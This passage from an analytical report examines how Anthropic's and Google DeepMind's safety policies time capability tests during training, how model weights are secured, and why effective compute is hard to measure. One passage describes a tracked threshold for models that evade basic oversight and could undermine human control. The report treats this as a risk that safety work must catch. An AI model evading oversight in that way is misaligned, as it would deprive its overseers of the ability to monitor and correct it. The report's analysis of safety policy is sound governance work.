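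Each fourfold interval therefore takes more calendar time than the one before, so the longest comes when the weights are most valuable. ZGCM-1 was still improving at programming and harder maths during that interval. If hacking skill develops like programming skill, the model would gain a good deal of it after the only mid-run test.

The sixfold buffer is supposed to make this long interval harmless. If the model crossed the warning threshold just after the test on day 22.5, it would need six times as much training to reach the capability threshold, which would take until day 135. The run ends on day 90, leaving a factor of 1.5 to cover post-training. But if the real buffer is only threefold, the model becomes dangerous on day 67.5. The final test begins on day 90, and if it takes 30 days, the result arrives on day 120. Even though the developer followed the testing timetable exactly, it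 would have held dangerous weights under the old security for more than seven weeks.

Adding tests on fixed dates late in the run would reduce this exposure more than a slight change to the multiple would. With tests on days 30, 60 and 90, effective compute would grow only twofold between the first two tests and 1.5-fold between the last two. This would require one more full round of testing from evaluators who may already be short of time. Anthropic's three-month limit was too long to help here, since a 90-day run can fit entirely inside it.

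### Why the rule needs a pause

So far the calculation covers only the time needed to get a test result, not the security lead time, which may be many months for a step such as SL2 to SL3.

Suppose the test on day 22.5 triggers, the result is available immediately, and ASL-3 security will take another 180 days. In the worst case, the previous model was just below the warning threshold. The new run passed that model's level on day 5.6, so it could reach the capability threshold, at six times that level, on day 34. If training continued, the run would finish on day 90 and ASL-3 security would be ready on day 202. The developer could hold dangerous, under-protected weights for up to 169 days, even with an immediate test result.

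A buffer wide enough to let this run finish would have to be sixteenfold. The tests would then trigger on models far below the dangerous level, and the developer would face constant false alarms. Anthropic chose to stop training instead. It set out what it would do in each case:

| What Anthropic finds | What it promised to do |
|---|---|
| The tests trigger and the next level's containment measures already exist | Make sure they are active, then continue training |
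| The tests trigger and the measures are not ready | Pause training and analyse how dangerous the model is |
| The analysis shows that the tests were too cautious | Write new tests and update the policy, then continue |
| The analysis shows that the model is close to the next level | Stay paused until it has defined the next safety level and put the containment measures in place |
| The model has already passed the next level | Lock down access to the weights immediately, consider deleting them, then revise the policy to prevent a repeat |
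| Better elicitation shows that a model already on sale can pass the tests | Stop offering it to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks |

In the example, a pause on day 22.5 would leave the developer with a checkpoint below the capability threshold while it built the missing security. The pause wouldn't protect the weights, but it would keep the model from becoming capable enough to need stronger protection. Securing the weights after the model has passed the threshold is a weaker remedy because, although it reduces the risk from then on, neither it nor deleting the weights can recover a copy that someone has already taken.

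Anthropic decides whether its own tests were too cautious, and it would lose money from a pause. Some discretion is unavoidable, because early-warning tests will trigger on some harmless models. But a company under commercial pressure will find it easier to conclude that a test was badly designed than that an expensive run must stop, and the first version of the policy didn't require any outsider to agree with that conclusion.

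If a pause left a cluster of Llama 3's size idle for 180 days, it would waste about $142 million of computing time at $2 per processor-hour, compared with about $53 million for the whole Llama 3 run. The developer could reduce that loss by using the processors for other research or to serve customers, but losing months to its competitors might hurt it more. Anthropic promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could pause, and to keep existing models available to its partners during a pause.

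In *Responsible Scaling*, Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues (2024) compared the policy with the British government's guidance for AI companies. They thought the policy's monitoring during training was "decently strong" and wanted other companies to adopt its commitment to pause. They also warned that if only one company pauses, its customers may move to a less careful one, and they asked developers to plan in advance how they would coordinate. Coordination would make it easier for a company to pause, but it would require companies to tell their competitors that they had found something dangerous.

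A pause doesn't stop post-training methods from improving either. Anthropic later estimated informally that such improvements are worth a threefold increase in effective compute per year. A test at the fourfold mark leaves a factor of 1.5 in the sixfold buffer, which threefold annual growth would use up in about four and a half months. In the worst case, the buffer would therefore run out during a six-month pause, even if nobody trained the model further.

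The better solution is to start the security work before a test triggers. Anthropic promised to forecast, before each run, how likely the model was to reach the next safety level, but said the forecasts were only for information. If staff thought there was a 10% chance that the run would trigger the tests, the policy had no rule for whether they should begin building ASL-3 security or wait and risk a pause.

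### The first year in practice

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed its own rules (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month limit. It had also replaced the draft tasks for self-copying without updating the policy, though on one reading the policy required an update.

The three-day delay did little harm, since it was a small part of the three months and Anthropic used the time to improve its elicitation. But it revealed a flaw in how the company had written the deadline. In the online discussion of Zach Stein-Perlman's post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024), one commenter pointed out that the old wording seemed to measure from the end of one round of tests to the end of the next. A team had to guess how long its tests would take to know when to start them. Setting a start date and a separate limit on how long the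 tests may take makes more sense for preventing overshoot, because the model can keep changing both before and during the tests.

Incomplete elicitation is the more serious problem. Some of the tests lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering, and best-of-N, in which it gives several answers and the evaluators keep the best. Anthropic believed it was unlikely to have substantially underestimated the model. Stein-Perlman disputed this, quoting the earlier report on Claude 3, in which the company expected that its evaluators had "substantially under-elicited capabilities". An Anthropic employee who had worked on the update replied that under-elicitation had indeed been significant, but that the model was too far from the thresholds for this to matter. Stein-Perlman agreed that better elicitation probably wouldn't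 have pushed the model over them.

So the tests probably gave the right answer that time, because the model was far from dangerous. A model close to the threshold would leave less margin for the same mistake. If poor elicitation hides a factor *e* in effective compute, the condition for avoiding overshoot becomes *I* × *d* × *e* ≤ *B*. With a fourfold interval and a sixfold buffer, hiding a factor of 1.5 leaves no allowance for testing time. Anthropic's teams informally estimated that three more months of elicitation work, with no further pretraining, would give Claude 3 Opus roughly a 30% chance of triggering at least one of their tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

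The review also found that Anthropic had not explicitly designed the tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer. The company said its techniques couldn't predict a buffer with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It considered this acceptable while abilities improved smoothly with scale, but thought precise predictions might become necessary later. This gap is more serious than the missed deadline because the timetable depends on the buffer. Without knowing whether the buffer is sixfold or twofold, nobody can tell whether a fourfold interval is short enough.

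Security also took time to put in place. Thirteen months after the policy began, Anthropic still described its ASL-3 security as a list of plans, though it said many of the measures were already in use. The measures included requiring hardware keys and a colleague's approval for access to the weights, research tools that worked without direct access to them, and fake weights to bait intruders. The company did not put ASL-3 security into force until May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4.

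### What versions 2.0 to 2.2 changed

Version 2.0 of the policy, which took effect on 15 October 2024, kept the factor of four but made it a trigger for a "comprehensive assessment". Staff would first check quickly whether a model was notably more capable than the last one they had comprehensively assessed. A model qualified if its performance on automated tests in risky fields corresponded to at least a fourfold increase in effective compute, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. The executive responsible for the policy could also order an assessment when neither condition was met.

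Anthropic said it moved from three months to six because the shorter limit had forced its teams to test often when they could have been testing more thoroughly and improving their methods. This was a fair reason, given what the review had found about elicitation. Testing carefully twice a year can reveal more than rushing through four assessments, as long as models don't change much in between.

Models may still change considerably between assessments. At Anthropic's estimated rate of a threefold improvement per year, six months of post-training progress is equivalent to multiplying effective compute by about 1.73. A model just short of both the fourfold and six-month triggers could therefore have almost 4 × 1.73, or about 6.9, times the effective compute of the last one assessed. That exceeds the old buffer before testing begins. With the three-month limit, the figure is 5.3.

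Stein-Perlman thought six months was acceptable for the time being, but objected that the new policy specified only that staff would make the preliminary checks "routinely". If they checked after five and a half months and again after seven and a half, the full assessment would begin well over six months after the last one. The Anthropic employee understood the policy to require an assessment at least every six months. Stein-Perlman accepted that this was surely the intention, but wanted the company to commit to it in writing so that outsiders could tell whether it had complied.

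Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer, explaining that the science of evaluations was "not currently mature enough" to say precisely how large a buffer should be. Evaluators instead had to forecast informally how much further training and elicitation would improve the results before the next round. This is more honest than using a number nobody could measure, but without a fixed value for *B*, outsiders can't use it to check the interval, and nobody can calculate how long a test may take.

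Other changes made the tests stricter. Anthropic dropped the 1% limit on post-training, and evaluators now had to consider what a realistic attacker could achieve with fine-tuning, tools and expert prompting. They also had to allow for improvements in the months after a theft. Most importantly, the company had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold, or else act as though the model had crossed it. An inconclusive test therefore became a reason to raise security, which it had not clearly been before.

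The new policy also let the company adjust the interval. If an assessment found a model only just below a threshold, the responsible executive could limit further scaling to less than fourfold until ASL-3 measures were in place. This is sensible, because a model known to be within a factor of two of the threshold shouldn't go through another fourfold increase without being tested. But evaluators would still need to estimate the distance to the threshold, which they had been unable to do for the buffer.

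Anthropic also aimed to meet the ASL-3 security standard, or come close, by the time a model could do a wide range of programming tasks that take a human expert two to eight hours. The first version had treated roughly this ability as a reason to require ASL-3. The new target was less strict, but it gave the security team a milestone to work towards before a model reached the thresholds that made the standard compulsory.

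Versions 2.1 and 2.2 did not change the testing triggers. Version 2.1, from March 2025, added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes and split the threshold for automating AI research in two. Version 2.2, from May 2025, no longer required ASL-3 security to withstand insiders who had, or could request, access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic argued that the dangers ASL-3 addresses don't warrant protection against such insiders. But these are the people who handle checkpoints during training, so the change matters more before release than after. The testing triggers remained in force until February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the policy around regular risk reports.

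### Comparing models during pretraining

Version 2.2 also has a rule that avoids much of the delay in testing. It applies when Anthropic has decided that a model needs ASL-3 security but can't put that security in place immediately. Until it can, the company promises not to train any other model of comparable or greater ability. Staff therefore compare any new model's performance during pretraining with that of the model that needs the protection. If the new model reaches the same effective compute, they pause training until the ASL-3 security is ready and they have established that it is sufficient.

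The comparison needs no biology experts or lengthy trials, because the evaluators have already done that work on the older model. They only have to detect when the new model matches it, which automated tests can do within hours or days. In the 90-day run that ends at 16 times its predecessor's effective compute, training would have to stop on day 5.6 if the predecessor needed ASL-3 security and didn't have it. The test in the original timetable would not begin until day 22.5.

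Anthropic told staff to expect such pauses and said that training could resume once ASL-3 security was in place, even if the safeguards against misuse by customers came later. That is the right order for protecting weights, because a thief can steal a model before the company releases it.

To shorten the wait, Anthropic could use an interim measure that offered the same assurance as the full standard but was quicker to set up, such as storing the weights on an isolated, single-purpose network. If no such measure was good enough, it would delete the weights, which it thought would rarely be necessary. An isolated network suits a finished model better than one in training, because a training run needs thousands of processors and many engineers with access to them.

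The comparison leaves no safety margin, because training pauses when the new model has already matched the dangerous older model. The last checkpoint may therefore be about as dangerous. It may be even more dangerous if staff compare a raw checkpoint with a finished model, because the high learning rate makes the checkpoint look less capable than it is. Pausing at half the older model's effective compute would leave room for this error, but training would stop sooner.

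The rule also can't apply to the first model that needs ASL-3 security, because there is no earlier one to compare it with. For that model, Anthropic still depended on the fourfold trigger, a month of testing and whatever security it had already built.

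## Google DeepMind's rule: from sixfold intervals to alert thresholds

In May 2024, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute, a rule much like Anthropic's. It has published no testing interval since February 2025. Since September 2025, the timing of a full assessment has depended mainly on when Google first offers a new model to people outside the company.

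### Version 1.0: a sixfold interval and a sixfold buffer

Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024), in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, said that Google DeepMind would test its models often enough to have warning before one reached a dangerous level of capability. Version 1.0 of the company's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines seven of these levels, called Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). A model reaches one CCL if it could significantly help a non-expert develop a known biological threat, and another if it could significantly speed up AI research at a leading laboratory, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress.

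Google DeepMind planned a set of "early warning evaluations" to detect models approaching a CCL. It aimed to run them after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. It also wanted to be confident that a model would pass them, triggering an alert, before a further sixfold increase in effective compute or three months of fine-tuning progress could bring it to the CCL.

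The company roughly estimated that a sixfold increase in effective compute corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large, though it noted that effective compute and size have no direct relationship. It didn't show its calculation, but a common rule of thumb gives a similar answer. Developers often increase training data in proportion to model size, so computation grows with the square of the size, and √6 is about 2.45. If better methods account for a factor of 1.5 and extra computation for the other 4, the model is only twice as large. A developer that had just tested a model the size of Llama 3, with 405 billion parameters, could train one with 810 billion to about a trillion before the next test was due.

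### No time left for the test itself

Anthropic's fourfold interval and sixfold buffer left room for effective compute to grow by a factor of 1.5 during a test. Google DeepMind's interval and buffer were both sixfold, so the condition for avoiding overshoot, *I* × *d* ≤ *B*, becomes 6 × *d* ≤ 6, and *d* can't exceed 1. Effective compute therefore can't grow at all while the evaluators work.

In the 90-day run that ends at 16 times its predecessor's effective compute, the sixfold test would begin on day 34. If the predecessor was just below the warning threshold, the new model would reach the CCL that day. A 30-day test would end on day 64, by which time the developer would have held dangerous weights for a month without knowing. Pausing the run during the test would stop the model from improving, but it would already be at the CCL.

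A model could also fall just short of both triggers, the sixfold increase and the three months of fine-tuning progress. Anthropic estimates that post-training improves threefold per year, or by a factor of about 1.3 in three months, so the model could be nearly 8 times ahead of the last one tested before either trigger applied.

This is a worst case, and six was the smallest buffer Google DeepMind would accept. Tests that triggered at a tenth of the dangerous level would have left a further factor of 1.67 to cover the time spent testing. But the company didn't say it would add any extra margin, and evaluators would have struggled to confirm even a sixfold buffer, as Anthropic found with its own. The flaw mattered little in May 2024, when Dragan and colleagues considered these risks beyond the reach of existing models.

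After an alarm, Google DeepMind would also have had to decide how much security the model needed, because it had described five levels of security, numbered 0 to 4, without assigning them to particular CCLs. Level 1, one step above the status quo, included locked-down storage for models and checkpoints. If a model set off an alarm before suitable security was ready, the company said it "would put on hold" further development or deployment, or take other steps, such as running more precise tests, to ensure that no model reached a CCL without that security.

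### How the number disappeared

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), published on 4 February 2025, dropped the sixfold interval, the sixfold buffer and the three-month limit. The company now intended to test its most powerful models "regularly", and to test any model that might be exceptionally more capable than earlier ones. An "alert threshold" would flag when a model might reach a CCL before the next round of tests. If progress sped up, the company could test more often or move the threshold.

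Google DeepMind gave no reason for dropping the numbers, though it explained other changes in footnotes, including why it had removed autonomy as a separate category of risk. The list of key updates in its announcement of the new version, *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), covers security recommendations, safeguards for released models and the risk of AI deliberately undermining human control, but doesn't mention the interval.

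So we can only guess at Google DeepMind's reasons. It may have had the same doubts about measuring a buffer that led Anthropic to drop its own four months earlier. Effective compute was also becoming a less reliable guide to ability, as became clear later with GPT-5. Either reason would have been respectable enough to publish.

In version 1.0, Google DeepMind said only that it was "aiming" to test at sixfold intervals. It planned to have the framework in place by early 2025, but removed the figures at about that time. In its February announcement, it said it had applied the framework to models such as Gemini 2.0, but not whether it had tested any of them at sixfold intervals.

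Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on 22 September 2025, linked the company's risk assessment to a model's first release outside Google. The table compares the four versions on the points that matter most for protecting weights.

| Version | When a full assessment is due | What happens if security isn't ready | Recommended security at the biological and cyber CCLs |
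|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (May 2024) | Every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress, as an aim | The company "would" halt development or deployment, or take other steps | None assigned |
| 2.0 (February 2025) | "Regularly", and for exceptional jumps in ability | The response "may involve" a halt | SL2 |
| 3.0 (September 2025) | Before the first external release, and again after a material gain in ability | No explicit halt | SL2 |
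| 3.1 (April 2026) | As in 3.0, with more detail on checking later versions | No explicit halt | SL2+ |

Version 2.0 weakened the promise of a halt and version 3.0 removed it, though the company's criteria for acceptable risk retain part of it. If an assessment shows that a model has reached a CCL, Google DeepMind accepts further development only if the weights are adequately secured. Safeguards against misuse by customers can wait until the company releases the model. As at Anthropic, security is therefore required before these safeguards, but only once an assessment has found the model dangerous.

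### The rule since April 2026

Under version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), staff carry out a "critical capability assessment" before the first external release of a new frontier model. They run the early warning evaluations, give the model suitable tools and computing power, and consider evidence from experts and outside testers where appropriate. They may skip the assessment for a small, low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if the responsible body within Google would accept the risk even if the model had reached a threshold.

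Later versions of the model first get a quicker check. After a post-training run, staff compare checkpoints with the last fully assessed one. In this "material capability change assessment", they look at the model's origin, size and general benchmark scores, and may run light versions of the early warning evaluations. They repeat the full assessment if the new version has new abilities that could undermine the earlier judgement that the model's risk was acceptable.

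How Google DeepMind classifies a model therefore affects how much testing it gets. The company treats two versions as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Carbon, Google’s new AI model* reports that Google unveiled Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October 2026, four weeks after introducing Gemini 4 Argon. If Carbon shares Argon's pretraining, it is a new version of the same model, and the quick check decides whether it needs a full assessment. Google's claim that Carbon is better than Argon at programming and cybersecurity seems a good reason to require one.

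During a full assessment, staff compare the model with the alert thresholds, which can draw on expert judgement as well as test scores. If the model reaches one, they estimate how far it is from the CCL and prepare a response, which usually means stronger protection. If they find the model is still far from the CCL and its risk is acceptable, they may move the alert threshold instead. This avoids acting on false alarms, but it lets the company change the threshold after seeing the result.

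By definition, an alert threshold should be far enough below a CCL to cover any capability gains before the next assessment. This is a better principle than a fixed multiple, because a developer planning a 16-fold increase needs more warning than one planning a twofold increase. But Google DeepMind says it sets these thresholds "marginally earlier" than the CCLs, which may not be nearly enough for a large training run.

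Suppose the alert threshold is two thirds of the effective compute at which a model reaches the CCL, and the predecessor in the 90-day example was just below that threshold. The new model would reach the CCL on day 8. If post-training took another 60 days and the full assessment 30 more, the result would arrive on day 180, when Google DeepMind would have held dangerous weights for nearly six months. It could prevent this by setting the threshold much lower or testing during the run, and its rules allow both. But the rules don't specify how far below the CCL the threshold must be, so outsiders can't check whether the gap is large enough.

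Version 3.1 also introduced Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), which mark abilities that could cause significant harm, but not the severe harm that CCLs cover. One TCL covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. The other covers models that understand their situation and evade basic oversight well enough that Google DeepMind can't rule out them significantly undermining human control.

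A TCL marks an ability that already needs some protection, while an alert threshold indicates that a more dangerous ability may be close. The two are easy to confuse because a model will usually reach both before a CCL. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a 2026 post by a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), welcomes the TCLs because they make the company manage risks earlier, but objects that Google DeepMind doesn't explain how "significant" harm from a biological attack differs from "severe" harm. The company also recommends a specific security level for weights at each CCL but none at the TCLs, where it only has to judge that the protection is adequate.

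### What protects the weights before an assessment

Until a model's first full assessment, its weights depend on whatever security Google already has. Google's *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) says that the company applies security measures before models reach CCLs, as part of its standard development process. Version 3.1 repeats this commitment with the qualifier "where appropriate", and adds that the company's actual security may commonly exceed the recommended minimum. This is plausible, since Google has long experience of defending large computer systems, but the company doesn't promise any particular level of security for a model it hasn't assessed.

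Google DeepMind recommends "Security Level 2+" for models that reach a biological, cyber or manipulation CCL. This level starts from RAND's SL2 and adds protection against insiders and well-resourced attackers outside government. The added measures may include a dedicated insider-risk team, background checks on staff with sensitive access, simulated attacks by skilled testers, and a team that can respond to intrusions at any hour.

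Many of these measures also protect unfinished models. An insider-risk team monitors employees whichever checkpoint they use, and a company can't set up such a team on the day a test comes back positive. Once Google has Security Level 2+ in place for one dangerous model, many of that level's measures should therefore protect the next model from its first checkpoint. The GovAI researcher considers the focus on insiders especially valuable.

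At Security Level 2+, Google DeepMind's recommendation still doesn't require a second person's approval before an engineer can open the file containing the weights. Background checks and monitoring may deter or catch a disgruntled engineer, but Google DeepMind lists measures to stop one person from accessing weights alone only at the next level, SL3, which it recommends for models that have substantially accelerated AI research.

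The company can also continue with security below the recommended level. It may judge its existing security adequate if, for example, that security matches or exceeds the protection of other models with similar abilities or risks. The reasoning is that a thief who can steal an equivalent model elsewhere gains little from stealing Google's. This clause, which first appeared in version 3.0, works only if the company knows how capable its model is and how well other companies protect theirs. Before testing, the company doesn't know how capable its model is, and competitors have good reasons to keep their security details secret.

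The reasoning could also be circular. Two laboratories with comparable models could each point to the other's SL2 security and conclude that SL2 was enough, although neither had reached the recommended level. The first company to develop a dangerous ability would have no comparable model to point to, and using a less dangerous one would defeat the purpose of the comparison.

Google DeepMind also reserves the right to decide on specific security measures when a model reaches a threshold, because it can't always predict what a future model will need. Waiting is sensible for details that depend on current methods of attack, but it is a poor way to plan hardware or facilities that take years to build, because work on them would start only after the dangerous weights existed.

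### Testing before release comes late for theft

METR's objection to concentrating tests just before release applies to this rule, as Argon shows. The Indian Express reported in *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google's new AI model* that Google's engineers were already using the model for daily tasks when the company introduced it on 30 September 2026. Outside Google, only trusted cybersecurity partners had access. In October the company published Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Thezvi's blog post *Gemini 4 Argon* quotes its finding that Google "cannot rule out" that the model, without safeguards, was approaching the CCLs for cyberattacks and biological weapons and the TCL for evading oversight. The assessment may have finished well before the report appeared, but people inside Google still had a capable model, and therefore one worth stealing, before outsiders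 did.

Google DeepMind says it manages risk throughout development, on various checkpoints and "as appropriate", so its staff may well test models much earlier than the rule requires. It also reviews certain high-risk internal uses, such as automating AI research, once a model has reached a relevant threshold, but someone first has to discover that the model has reached it. For a new frontier model, the only full assessment with a fixed deadline is the one before external release. Version 3.0 gave the end of pretraining as an example of when staff might test a model's general abilities, while version 3.1 mentions only the end of post-training.

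Much therefore depends on the company's own judgement, and outsiders have few ways to check it. The GovAI researcher complains that the company doesn't say who can block a release, when it will involve outside experts, or what happens when its own teams disagree. thezvi argues more broadly that moving from fixed rules to overall judgements works in a company with a strong safety culture and fails completely in one without it. In the same post, thezvi calls the practical decisions of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reasonable so far, but complains that none of them is willing to commit to anything.

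### Google's case for limited security

Google DeepMind argues against stricter security mainly because it slows innovation, and for some dangers the benefit wouldn't justify the slowdown. In version 3.1 it accepts that states might want to steal a model that greatly helps with cyberattacks. But it expects defenders to adapt and to use AI themselves, so it considers anything above Security Level 2+ probably unwarranted. For biological weapons, it argues that the people who would gain most from a model's help have few or moderate resources and probably couldn't carry out a sophisticated theft.

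The biological argument leaves out the possibility that the thief and the eventual user are different people. An employee or a better-resourced group could steal the weights and publish them, and an amateur could download them. Google DeepMind itself describes a leak of such weights as potentially highly damaging. The cyber argument is stronger because defenders can use a comparable model to find and fix flaws. But they need time to do so, and a thief could start using a stolen model immediately.

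Google DeepMind also argues that strong security at one laboratory helps little unless the rest of the field adopts it, and calls this a collective-action problem. Suppose three laboratories have equivalent models, and an attacker has an independent 30% chance of stealing each one. The chance of stealing at least one is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. If one laboratory cuts its own risk to 5%, the attacker's overall chance falls only to about 53%. If all three do so, it falls to about 14%.

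The calculation changes when only one laboratory's model has the dangerous ability. Cutting that laboratory's risk of theft from 30% to 5% then reduces the attacker's overall chance of stealing that ability by the same amount, whatever the other laboratories do. A new frontier model is often in this position during training and the months before release, so the collective-action argument is weakest when nobody has fully tested the model.

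In version 2.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind said its adoption of the framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar measures. It later dropped that condition, but it still believes its security recommendations will work only if the whole field follows them. It reserves its strongest recommendation, SL4, for models that could fully automate the work of any of its teams improving AI, and stresses that the field must adopt that level together. It also acknowledges that such security will take time to build, so waiting for competitors to agree would leave less time to build it.

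## GPT-5: a stronger model from what was probably less training compute

The testing rules at Anthropic and Google DeepMind assumed that a developer can tell how far a new model is beyond the last one it tested. OpenAI's GPT-5 casts doubt on that assumption. It was the company's most capable model when it came out in August 2025, but OpenAI probably used less compute to train it than it used for GPT-4.5, released about six months earlier.

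### How Epoch AI compared the two models

OpenAI has not published the training compute for GPT-5 or GPT-4.5, so Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) relies on indirect evidence, which is fairly good for GPT-4.5. In a separate analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated from satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona and a third party's figures that the GPT-4.5 training run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 processors. It estimated that the run lasted 90 to 165 days. At the speed Meta got from H100s, the low estimates give about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations and the high estimates about 5.7 × 10²⁶, which is 3 to 15 times the total for Llama 3.

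Epoch AI gives no number for GPT-5's training compute and argues instead from OpenAI's situation. Until 2024, most developers used about a hundred times as much computation for pretraining as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers developed new reinforcement learning methods for "reasoning models", which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Epoch AI estimates that a developer using these methods could match an older model's performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. The developer might spend $20 million on pretraining instead of $200 million, while still spending $2 million on post-training.

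OpenAI could have applied the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments, training tasks and time, while Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at programming. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI therefore did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model. The comparison covers only the final training runs. OpenAI probably used more computation to develop GPT-5 overall, since its spending on computing for research and training rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

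The argument is weakest on how much reinforcement learning GPT-5 received. If GPT-5's pretraining used a tenth as much computation as GPT-4.5's, its post-training would have had to use nine times as much as its pretraining to make up the difference. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the computation used for reinforcement learning can grow tenfold every four months. At that rate, if it began at 1% of pretraining in September 2024, it would have reached about 560% by August 2025, short of the 900% needed. If it began at 2%, it would have passed 1,100%. Epoch AI puts the share for OpenAI's earlier reasoning models anywhere from 1% to 30%, so the conclusion depends on Epoch AI's judgement that OpenAI wasn't ready to do reinforcement learning on such a scale. That judgement is plausible, but the evidence supports only the conclusion that GPT-5 probably used less training compute.

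### What a count of operations would have missed

If Epoch AI is right, a developer that tested after every fourfold increase in raw training compute would have tested GPT-4.5 and skipped GPT-5, because GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, and the hardware figures put GPT-4.5 at 6 to 27 times that. Yet GPT-4.5 was the disappointing model. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at programming than a smaller Anthropic model.

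GPT-5 was an extreme case, but most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, according to Epoch AI. A developer counting only raw operations could have gone from GPT-4 to the reasoning models without ever reaching the fourfold mark.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind counted effective compute instead. Calculating this for GPT-5 would have required the number of operations, which OpenAI knew, and the efficiency of its new training methods relative to the old ones, which was much harder to get. If GPT-5 used half as many operations as GPT-4.5, its methods had to be at least eight times as efficient for effective compute to increase fourfold. Epoch AI's tenfold estimate would give a fivefold increase and trigger a test. With the same estimate, effective compute would only double if GPT-5 used a fifth as many operations,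 and no test would be due.

Epoch AI describes its tenfold figure as rough, because it had limited data and the saving varies between benchmarks. A developer could estimate the saving more accurately by training pairs of models, with and without the new method, at several sizes. But it would have to do this before the main run, while it was still improving the method, and then assume that the result held for a much larger model. Otherwise it could only estimate the saving from tests of the finished model, and by then it would no longer need a rule for when to test.

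Timing is also a problem, because a schedule tied to total operations would count post-training as almost nothing. In Epoch AI's example, post-training uses 1% of the original computing budget and saves nine tenths of the pretraining. On a cluster running a 90-day job, 1% of the work takes less than a day, although preparing and running reinforcement learning takes longer in practice.

### Measuring effective compute from loss

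Anthropic estimated effective compute mainly from a model's loss. A common formula, which Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, also use, gives the loss of a model with *p* parameters after training on *d* tokens:

loss = floor + *a*/*p*^*m* + *b*/*d*^*n*

The floor is the error that remains because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term shrinks as the model grows and the third as the training data grows. Computation is roughly 6 × *p* × *d*, and if a developer divides it well between size and data, the part of the loss above the floor falls as computation to the power −*mn*/(*m* + *n*). The developer can then convert an old and a new loss into a rise in effective compute:

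rise = ((old loss − floor) / (new loss − floor))^((*m* + *n*)/*mn*)

Suppose *m* and *n* are both 0.3, which makes the outer exponent 6.67, and the loss falls from 2.00 to 1.95. Effective compute has then risen by a factor of 2.4 if the floor is 1.6, 3.4 if it is 1.7, and 6.8 if it is 1.8. The same measurement can therefore fall short of a fourfold trigger or go well past it, depending on the floor, which no one can observe directly. In a real fit the exponent changes along with the floor, which narrows the spread but doesn't eliminate it.

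Fitting the curve takes care. Lourie, Cho and colleagues fitted it to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and checked it on models of up to 268 million. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate, at each size, they couldn't see the law. With 64 combinations it was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Large developers can easily afford this search because models this small are cheap to train, but the paper warns that small errors compound when the loss is extrapolated to larger models.

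A more basic difficulty is that loss tracks ability only when the training data stays the same. Lourie and colleagues rely on a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and others that models trained on the same data to equal loss have equal abilities, even when their sizes and architectures differ. This finding is more useful for comparing checkpoints within one stage of a run than for comparing a new model with last year's, because developers change their data between generations and sometimes in the middle of a run, as ZGCM-1's developers did.

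The comparison also depends on the text used to measure loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, using a test of conversational question answering. The RedPajama models reached good scores sooner when loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models did when it was measured on code in 100 programming languages. A developer could therefore choose a reasonable text for measuring loss and still rank the models in the wrong order.

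### Reinforcement learning and reasoning at run time

Loss measures how well a model predicts text that someone else wrote, while reinforcement learning rewards correct proofs and programs that run. A model can learn to check its work and abandon bad approaches without getting better at predicting ordinary web pages. If it learns to find and exploit software flaws this way, its loss may hardly change. Epoch AI's tenfold estimate is the closest thing to a measurement of this effect, but it compares benchmark performance with pretraining compute rather than loss, and the benchmarks don't test dangerous abilities.

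Letting a model think for longer before it answers doesn't change its weights, so its loss on a fixed text stays exactly the same, but its ability can change. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) had models solve school maths problems by answering directly, by writing out their reasoning first, or by reasoning through each problem five times and giving the most common answer. The benefit of written reasoning grew as the models became more capable, so an evaluator who knew only the loss would have underestimated the stronger models most.

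Repeated attempts work the same way. A model that succeeds at a task 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. This helps most when the attacker can recognise success immediately, as when a program breaks into a computer, and less when each attempt takes weeks of laboratory work. A thief also has to pay for the computation, so a small group would get less from a stolen reasoning model than a state would.

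Developers can partly correct for the problem by counting reinforcement learning compute separately. Epoch AI says that tripling post-training compute with the new methods was at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. If post-training uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, quadrupling it adds only 3% to the total. A separate count would show the fourfold increase and could trigger a test.

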